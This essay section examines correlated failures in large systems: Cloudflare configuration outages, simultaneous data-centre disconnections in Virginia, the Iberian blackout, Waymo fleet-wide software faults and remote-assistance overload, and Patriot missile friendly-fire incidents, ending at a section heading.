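Cloudflare's next outage, on 5 December 2025, shows this even more clearly. That week researchers had disclosed a critical weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. To protect its customers, Cloudflare had to raise the maximum request size its firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. Engineers released this urgent change gradually, then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they switched it off through a system that changed the whole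 network within seconds.

To do so they used a kill switch for firewall rules, which had worked well in earlier incidents. Cloudflare (2025) explains that nobody had used it on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but a later piece of code failed when it tried to read the results the rule would have produced. The bug had been there for years. It affected only customers who were on the older proxy and used a particular set of rules, but they accounted for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic. Their websites returned errors for about 25 minutes.

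*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, points out that a safety feature had created a new way to fail, much as Perrow would have predicted. It also warns against reading too much into two outages in a month, since random accidents tend to come in clusters. If a year has twelve independent accidents, the chance that each month has exactly one is about 1 in 18,600. The warning is fair as applied to Cloudflare's general reliability, but both outages involved a change that reached every machine within seconds. Cloudflare had identified this danger after the first outage but had not finished fixing it when the second occurred.

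Cloudflare concedes in its plan that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". A company can keep a fast route for emergencies and use slower routes for everything else. The fast route is less dangerous if each machine can fall back on its last good file, because that protection works even when every machine receives the update at once.

### Failures since the programme began

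The repair programme itself caused a later failure. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks so that traffic can reach those addresses. Staff used to remove unwanted blocks by hand. As part of Code Orange, engineers wrote a program to do this automatically, and on 20 February 2026 it began removing blocks that customers were still using.

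*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traces this to a request that should have returned only the blocks awaiting deletion. The programmers had left a setting in the request blank, so the database service returned every block. The program worked through the list gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. At that pace, it would have withdrawn the rest in under two and a half more hours. Cloudflare gives the outage's total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, although its timeline covers only about five hours.

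Gradual application therefore limited the damage, but a person had to notice the problem and stop the program. The automatic rollback planned for this part of the network was not yet running. Cloudflare had tested what happened when a customer removed an address block, but not when a program did so unprompted. The faulty program also started ten minutes after its release was complete, so health checks that ended with the release would have missed the problem. Cloudflare has since planned a circuit breaker that stops changes when address blocks disappear too quickly or too many disappear.

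Some customers could restore their own service through the control panel, but Laravel, which runs a hosting service for web developers, found that option locked and was down for about three and a quarter hours (Laravel, 2026).

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced the end of the programme on 1 May. The company had also given engineers other ways to reach 18 essential tools during an outage, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill in April. These preparations were overdue, because engineers had trouble reaching the tools they needed when Cloudflare's own network failed in both 2019 and 2025. AI programs now check all new code against a list of rules, one of which forbids the instruction that crashed the proxy in November. Cloudflare expects that the system would now catch the same bad feature file before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic.

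The faults reported in late 2026 have been small. outages.live's *Increased HTTP 5xx Errors in Brussels* (2026) repeats a Cloudflare notice about server errors in that one city on 23 November. The site's *Firewall Configuration Delay* (2026) reports that some customers' firewall changes were slow to take effect on 25 November, and its *Network Performance Issues in Dallas and Amsterdam* (2026) repeats a Cloudflare notice about slow connections on 3 December. Outage.Report's *Is Cloudflare down?*, which tracks user reports, had recorded no major outage since December 2025 when it was checked in September, but it had missed the February failure.

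This record is consistent with failures now being limited to small parts of the network, but it is weak evidence that the programme worked. Under the old methods, Cloudflare had gone more than six years without an outage as bad as the one in November 2025, so we would expect seven months without another even if nothing had changed. Better evidence would be a count of the bad configuration changes the new system has stopped, with the share of traffic each had reached by then.

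## Data centres that left the power grid together in July 2024

On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia that drew about 1,500 megawatts from the power grid switched to their own backup supplies, most of them at the same moment. The switching equipment was far simpler than Cloudflare's bot filter. Much of it only counted voltage dips and switched to backup power on the third. The danger therefore came from how many buildings in one area used similar equipment, and had very little to do with the equipment's capability.

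### Six dips in 82 seconds

The fullest account is *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. At about 7 p.m. a lightning arrester, which protects a line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Utilities program lines to switch back on after a pause, because many short circuits on overhead lines clear by themselves. There were three automatic attempts to reconnect this line at each end, and the first attempts at the two ends coincided, so there were six short circuits in 82 seconds, including the original. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but each time the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

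Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over as soon as the voltage dips, and generators for longer outages. Battery systems usually return the building to the grid once the voltage recovers. But some data centres also have systems that count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, move the building to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand.

The third voltage dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours, although the voltage had been low for only a sixth of a second in total. NERC does not say how many data centres left. It puts a typical central backup unit at 2 to 5 megawatts, so 1,500 megawatts would correspond to 300 to 750 such units.

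The sudden surplus of generation pushed up the grid's frequency, and the voltage rose because less power was flowing through the lines. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and took about four minutes to settle. It moved so little because the whole eastern grid shares it, whereas voltage depends on local conditions. The voltage reached 7 per cent above its nominal level, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which hold voltage up. NERC judged that neither rise was dangerous on this occasion, and the data centres reconnected without causing problems.

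### A sensible rule for one building

The counting rule makes sense for an owner, because three dips in a minute suggest a problem with the local network and the batteries can supply the building only briefly. A single 50-megawatt data centre leaving a grid that serves 100,000 megawatts of demand makes no noticeable difference. When a data centre adds to trouble on the grid, its own event log doesn't show a problem, as POWER Magazine points out, so the owner has no reason from experience to change the rule.

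Grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not of so many customers, and NERC (2026) acknowledges that planning studies had not predicted these losses. The result was a correlated failure like that of the German solar inverters, but here it also mattered that so many data centres stood close together, because a voltage dip affects only nearby equipment.

NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the counting rule and the automatic attempts to switch the line back on. Both safeguards worked as intended. The recorded times of the dips show when other counting rules would have been triggered.

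| Rule for leaving the grid | Time after the first dip |
|---|---|
| Two dips within a minute | 0.5 seconds |
| Three dips within a minute (typical) | 16 seconds |
| Four dips within a minute | 21 seconds |
| Five dips within a minute | Never |
| Three dips within ten seconds | Never |

If the data centres had been divided among the first three rules, they would all still have left within 21 seconds, too little time for operators to do much. Varied settings would have reduced the total loss only if some of those settings had kept buildings connected. The utility could also have prevented three dips within a minute by waiting at least 31 seconds between attempts to re-energise the line, though the line would stay out of service longer after a passing fault. NERC advises utilities to consider data centres when they program these attempts.

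### A larger loss two years later

A similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in February 2025, according to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region. On the morning of 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure put another 230-kilovolt line out of service. The line's protection worked correctly, but data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts left the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts to leave. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two figures and nearly 4 per cent of demand on its grid at the time. Its operators cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes.

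This event was more worrying than the one in 2024 because of its second wave. The first group all disconnected in response to the same fault, and their disconnection then triggered the second group's. This second wave, an example of tight coupling, happened too quickly for anyone in a control room to prevent it.

AI computing is increasing the amount of load that could be lost at once. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites, including data centres and cryptocurrency mines, and forecasts up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). The loss in July 2026 was about 38 per cent of the present load. The same share of 40 gigawatts would be about 15 gigawatts, ten times the loss in 2024. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because new sites will not all be close enough together to be affected by the same voltage dip, and many will have to meet stricter rules. The two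 events also differed in their details, so comparing their sizes does not measure growth precisely.

### The collapse in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

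Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power pulls the voltage down. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose at neighbouring plants, which had protective equipment that disconnected them if the voltage went too high.

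At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, and within another two seconds 928 megawatts disconnected across several provinces. By 12:33:21 the ordinary power lines to France had disconnected too. Including smaller plants, the grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds. PJM coped with a larger loss in July 2026, but its grid is much larger and it lost customer demand rather than generation.

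Protective settings contributed to the problem. ENTSO-E's panel found that some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and some did so instantly, without the delay that lets a brief spike pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts and required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.

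The panel blamed other factors besides the settings. Its simulations suggest that larger reserves of equipment to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Operators had to switch this equipment on by hand. They had connected about 58 per cent of Spain's by 12:32 and had no time to connect the rest. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the final report's finding that Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with many more heavy spinning generators to steady the grid. This contradicts a popular explanation that the blackout happened because the grid had too few of them.

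### When varied settings help

Varied settings are safer if each disconnection reduces the strain on the equipment still connected. When German solar installations switch off because the frequency is too high, the frequency falls, and installations with higher thresholds may not need to switch off. In Spain, each disconnection raised the voltage and brought the next plant closer to its threshold. Varied settings are dangerous in that situation because the most sensitive plants can start a cascade that reaches the others.

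When some data centres disconnect after a voltage dip, they help raise the voltage for the rest. But if too many disconnect, the voltage rises too high and causes others to disconnect, as it did in July 2024. The best arrangement is therefore probably to vary how data centres respond to dips, while requiring all of them to tolerate voltage well above normal.

### Rules for riding through a dip

A ride-through rule requires equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance, or to return almost immediately afterwards. In 2019, PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for wind and solar plants, whose inverters had been disconnecting too readily. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) compares the newer rules for data centres.

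| Grid company | Main requirement after or during a voltage dip |
|---|---|
| PJM (proposed) | Return to 90 per cent of earlier consumption within 2 seconds of the voltage recovering |
| ERCOT, in Texas | The same, with some parts delayed until 2028 |
| MISO, in the central states (draft) | Return to 90 per cent within 1 second |
| Dominion, in Virginia | Stay connected through at least six attempts to restore a line, each lasting 50 to 70 thousandths of a second |
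| American Electric Power | Stay connected through at least two voltage disturbances in a row |

Dominion's rule closely matches the fault of July 2024. A data centre that leaves the grid at the third dip would break that rule but could still meet American Electric Power's.

These rules change the shared threshold at which data centres disconnect, but they don't remove it. Owners who want as much protection as possible have reason to set their equipment to the minimum the rules require, so a slightly deeper or longer dip than the rules cover could still make them all disconnect together. None of the five rules, as Egan and Choi summarise them, requires settings to vary above the minimum.

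PJM's proposal also leaves out sites smaller than 50 megawatts. A hundred sites of 40 megawatts would together draw 4 gigawatts, more than PJM lost in July 2026. In Spain, rooftop solar systems too small for grid operators to monitor also disconnected as the voltage rose.

### Reconnection and load shedding

Data centres can also cause trouble when they reconnect. If 1,260 megawatts of demand came back at once, the grid would suddenly be short of power. NERC therefore recommends that agreements with large customers limit how quickly they reconnect, known as their ramp rate. PJM plans to develop such limits in early 2027. The need to reconnect by hand may have helped in 2024, because people at different companies were unlikely to do it at the same second.

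Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers when the frequency falls too low, could not have helped in Virginia, where operators needed to reduce generation. In Spain and Portugal it activated as designed but could not stop the collapse. The frequency was falling because so many plants had disconnected, but the underlying problem was high voltage, which tends to rise further when customers are cut off. ENTSO-E's panel recommends defence plans that react to rapid voltage changes, and automatic switching of the equipment that absorbs reactive power. It also wants load shedding to avoid disconnecting useful solar generation along with the customers.

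### Alerts, deadlines and objections

NERC published its review of the Virginia event in January 2025 and sent utilities an alert that September. The replies showed that most lacked adequate procedures for data centres. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). According to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), it was only the third alert at that level in NERC's history. It listed seven actions, such as modelling data centres separately from other industry, testing them before they open and recording how they behave during faults. Utilities had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for not taking these actions.

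On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year, with "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". The largest loss so far came six days later. NERC's first standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They will not include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. PJM filed its own ride-through rule with FERC on 16 November.

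Data centre owners can object that staying connected exposes computers and cooling equipment to the disturbances that backup systems are meant to avoid, and that older equipment may not be able to comply. Regulators have made allowances for such concerns. In its alert, NERC asks for better ride-through only up to the limits of the equipment. After a first round of comments, it also raised its proposed size threshold from 20 to 50 megawatts (Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*, 2026). Texas exempts data centres that were running or had signed a connection agreement before 14 November 2025.

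PJM's proposal weakens the objection about protecting equipment, because it lets a data centre draw less from the grid during a deep voltage dip and protect its computers with batteries, provided that the building returns to its normal draw within two seconds. The cost of changing older equipment is a better argument for giving owners time than for exempting them, because existing sites caused the losses.

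Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, also disputes the worry that strict rules will slow construction, noting that the first data centres built to Texas's new standard are about to open. Cooper runs the energy company ON.energy, and a few openings cannot show how many projects the rule delayed.

PJM wants its rule to take effect on 16 January 2027 and would give existing data centres a year to comply. If FERC agrees, they will have until January 2028, three and a half years after the first large loss in Virginia.

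## Waymo's driverless fleet: fewer crashes, shared failures

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, owns all its cars and can change how they all drive within days, whereas data-centre owners may need years to change their equipment. Waymo's cars seem to injure far fewer people than human drivers do over the same distance. But they run the same software and get help from the same small group of people, so several have sometimes made the same mistake on the same day.

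### Injury crashes per million miles

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its safety analysis, which covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, compares the cars' rate of injury crashes per mile, regardless of fault, with benchmarks for human drivers. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8. Waymo puts the reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death at 95 per cent.

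Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends on the choice of benchmark. An earlier version of its safety page specified benchmarks for surface streets (ordinary roads other than freeways), so the comparison probably reveals little about freeway driving. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, argues in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the company keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. The fleet has also driven too few miles to settle much about deaths. The US has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over this distance.

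The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Robotaxi companies report minor bumps that most drivers would never mention to the police, so the institute's researchers judged which crashes were serious enough for a police report. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, only 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving automated cars met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these more serious crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

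The 68 per cent reduction is consistent with Waymo's 82 per cent, because the institute also counted crashes without injuries. The institute's figure depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to include. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's, the reduction would have been 37 per cent, which is still substantial. Austin was an exception to the good results, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

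Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet expanded, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. If the robotaxis replaced human drivers mile for mile, the city still had fewer crashes than it would have had without them.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then crosses in turn. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that a car may also ask a person, called a remote assistant, to confirm that it is safe to cross. The car waits for the answer and does the driving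 itself.

Waymo (2026) described the evening to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. The cars had few problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. their requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, about two stops per car. Some accounts wrongly report these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Not all the stops involved traffic lights, and over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. The cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

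The city's emergency services had a worse impression. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked traffic at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it to make room for more fire engines. A third held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

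Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Knight Capital could have ended its faulty trading by disconnecting a router, but a stopped car is still in the road. A kill switch for a fleet therefore has to include a means of moving the cars out of the way.

San Francisco admits that it cannot separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the blackout, which would have caused traffic jams anyway. It also cites an earlier incident, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the same hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

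### Seventy assistants for three thousand cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). That is plenty if the cars run into difficulties independently, but in a blackout they all need help at once.

An invented example shows how abruptly such an arrangement can fail. Suppose 3,000 cars share 70 assistants, who each take 30 seconds to handle a request and can therefore answer 140 a minute between them. Each car normally asks for help once every 30 minutes of driving, but once every five in a blackout.

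| Cars in the blackout | Time from request to answer, once it settles |
|---|---|
| None | 30 seconds |
| 250 | Under a minute |
| 500 | Nearly 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | Nearly 7 minutes |
| 3,000 | 16 minutes |

With 250 cars in the blackout, the assistants can barely keep up. With 500, they can't. If all requests join one queue, cars in cities with normal power then wait as long as those in the blackout. Twice as many assistants would be enough for 1,000 cars, but in an emergency that affected the whole fleet, cars would still wait nearly six minutes.

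Real queues can be worse than this because stopped cars can block each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed this happening with some robotaxis in San Francisco. Somebody then has to free the cars in the right order, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. Smith also questions whether a car that waits in a traffic lane for advice should be called "level 4", the engineering term for vehicles that can reach a safe state without human help. Stopping is usually safe for one car that can't tell how to proceed, but it becomes dangerous when dozens stop on an ambulance's route.

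People were too slow to approve the Waymo cars' requests for confirmation, and the delay mattered because the cars were cautious. The usual worry about human approval, for example in choosing military targets, is that people approve too readily. Waymo had introduced the requests in its early days, when it had fewer cars. Like the German solar cut-off, the rule became a problem when applied at scale.

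Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out and notify the cars there, which then don't need to ask remote assistance about dark lights, according to Waymo director Chinmay Jain (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Notifying the cars is a better fix than hiring more assistants, since it works for any number of cars. It removes a check on the car's judgement, although the 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the judgement is usually sound. It also requires a working connection to the cars. The December outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an earthquake could do the same over a larger area.

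When city supervisors questioned Waymo in March 2026, its representatives would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic and could not give the number of extra staff, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) notes that from July 2026 a state law requires robotaxi companies to let emergency workers reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. This should shorten calls to the hotline, but a quick answer helps little if nobody can move the car.

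### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025, after years of testing. The following spring, some of its cars drove into roadworks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April 2026, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo says the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

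Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and installed new software on every driverless car between 16 and 29 June. The software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Sataua dates the gradual return of passenger rides to late July.

The repair was not good enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited three cars that entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Another Waymo tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

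On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order will stand until the company shows that its cars can respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides for the second time that year, in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, and its cars still carry passengers on surface streets.

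Waymo says none of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. That may be partly luck, since construction workers were on foot nearby, and eleven incidents are too few to estimate from them how often such a mistake would end in a crash.

### One release, every car

The clearest example of a fault reaching a whole fleet at once involves school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how some of the company's cars stopped and then drove on too early. The software already had a feature that moved a car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and that feature had not caused this problem before. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated the car as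 blocking the school bus and drove it on to make room.

Two features that were reasonable on their own had combined to create a danger, as Perrow would have expected. Waymo had deployed the release broadly by mid-September and found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September. The company appears to have released the software over several weeks, but the gradual start did not expose the fault, perhaps because too few of the first cars met a stopped school bus. All 3,067 driverless cars received the faulty software, and Waymo installed the correction on all of them in stages between 5 and 17 November. In the meantime, police had issued 12 citations, but no collisions had occurred.

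| Fault | Cars recalled | How quickly a measure reached every car |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | 56 days after the first known case |
| Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane | 3,791 | The same day, by restricting where and when cars drive |
| Entering freeway construction zones, spring 2026 | 3,871 | 79 days after the first listed case, with earlier limits on freeway driving |
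| Entering closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | 4,488 | Within days of the last listed cases, by keeping cars off freeways |

The flooded-road recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car drove slowly into deep water. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), every car in the fleet was under new restrictions by the end of that day. This is an advantage of identical copies, since human drivers learn very little from another driver's mistake of this kind. The sceptics in section two could fairly cite it as a response much faster than the growth of the fleet. But restrictions are easier to spread than repairs. The June software reached every car in two weeks and left them all with much the same weakness on freeways.

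Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, the second for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers writes that each recall seems to cover the whole fleet, and that by 30 November Waymo had repaired one fault but was still working on a final remedy for the other.

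### Permits before and recalls after

Federal regulators oversee a car's driving software through recalls after it is on the road, and do not approve it beforehand. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and describe the remedy, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. With ordinary cars, the manufacturer then writes to the owners, who take their cars to a dealer. Waymo owns all its cars and usually installs the corrected software before it files the report, so for Waymo a recall mainly creates a public record and a legal duty to finish the repair. After the flooded-road report, for example, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was missing and required an amended report.

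California requires companies to get approval before each stage of operation. The DMV issues permits for testing and then for deployment, and approves each company's operational design domain, the places and conditions in which its cars may drive. The Public Utilities Commission separately permits companies to carry passengers, first in a pilot programme and then as a full service. Cars with a driver and cars without one need different permissions. Before carrying passengers, a company new to the programme must also attest that its cars have had 30 days of experience on California roads.

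These steps resemble the staged release of software, with cities and types of road as the stages. The DMV can also move a company back one stage, as it did in November when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep operating on streets. This restriction is more targeted than suspending the whole permit, and regulators are probably more willing to impose it because most of the service continues.

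In January 2026 the commission asked whether a company should have to repeat the 30-day attestation when it adds a new type of road, such as freeways. Waymo opposed the idea, arguing that companies already in service have the experience the rule was meant to ensure. The freeway incidents weaken this argument, because experience on streets did not prevent them. But 30 days would probably not have revealed the problem either, since the first case in the recall report came five months after freeway rides began.

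Expanding in geographical stages helps even less against a failure like the one in the blackout, which depended on how many cars needed help at once and happened in a city where Waymo had driven for years. San Francisco therefore wants requirements that grow with the fleet as well as with the service area, including emergency plans and drills with the fire and police departments. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should also set rules for remote assistance. A simple rule would require a company to show, before adding cars, that its remote assistants could handle every car in one city requesting help within the same few minutes.

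### Can a low average outweigh a bad day?

By Waymo's own figures, its cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. At the four million miles a week they drove in early 2026, that is roughly 12 crashes avoided a week, or 650 a year. To cancel this benefit, a fleet-wide failure would have to cause about 650 injury crashes every year, or 6,500 once a decade. No failure in the company's record has caused nearly that many. If the institute's lower estimate of the benefit is more accurate, the margin is smaller but still wide.

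Human drivers also fail together when ice, fog or traffic-light outages affect thousands of them at once, and nobody can correct their habits with a software update. It would be a mistake to give up a large, steady reduction in injuries because of shared failures that have so far mostly caused traffic jams.

But the average leaves out some of the harm, because neither the 1,593 long stops in San Francisco nor the ambulance's delay counts as a crash. The city reported no injuries from the stopped cars, but it did not say what happened to the patient who was waiting. The two kinds of harm also fall on different people. Pedestrians and passengers benefit from careful driving, while a fleet-wide stoppage may harm people at home who need an ambulance.

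Miles are also the wrong unit for measuring the risk of a shared fault. Each mile tests whether a car can avoid a pedestrian, so 271 million miles provide strong evidence on that question. But a bad software release affects every car, so the relevant sample is the number of releases, which is far smaller. If one release in a hundred contained a dangerous fault, a company that had issued 30 releases would still have a 74 per cent chance of never having seen such a fault. The fleet has likewise met very few emergencies on the scale of the December blackout.

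The benefit grows roughly in proportion to the miles driven, but the harm from a shared failure may grow faster, because stopped cars block one another and compete for the same assistants and recovery crews. San Francisco says it is more concerned about a much larger fleet in a much larger disaster than about what happened in December. Reimer thinks matching human drivers is only a starting point and that an expanding fleet has to be "magnitudes safer".

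To judge that risk, outsiders would need to know how many cars stopped in each emergency, where and for how long. Waymo released its December totals voluntarily but claims confidentiality for the detailed reports it files with the state. San Francisco has asked the commission to reject such claims for stops on public roads, so that the city's emergency planners can use the data.

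## Patriot missiles and Gaza target lists: when human approval fails

People who approve the use of weapons may agree too readily, which is a different problem from the overload of Waymo's remote assistants. In 2003, the crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries had too little time for a single decision, while Israeli intelligence officers twenty years later had, by some of their own accounts, too many decisions to make.

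### Two friendly aircraft in eleven days

A Patriot battery uses radar and computers to find aircraft and missiles, and fires its own missiles at them. John Hawley, an American army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop"). Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft.

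On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. FlightGlobal reported that the crew were watching up to 50 radar tracks at the time.

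Several safeguards had failed before that minute began. The computer's criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery could have checked a second, simpler identification code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio link through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, but it means being cut off from headquarters and has nothing to do with the firing mode.)

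The British summary does not name the firing mode, but it describes the crew as launching the missile themselves. Any human approval added little, because nearly everything the crew knew came from the system they were supposed to check. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

In the second case, which followed the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April the screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later blamed on electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending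 only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Using its own seeker, the Patriot missile found an American F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

Central Command, which ran the war, described the error differently. According to its summary, as given in a press report kept by the AI Incident Database, a battery and the coordination centre above it both mistook the jet itself for a missile. In both accounts, the screens showed a missile where there was none. In Hawley's account, the time available hardly matters, because the officer whose order released the missile did not know he was approving a launch.

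### Trust, training and 41,000 flights

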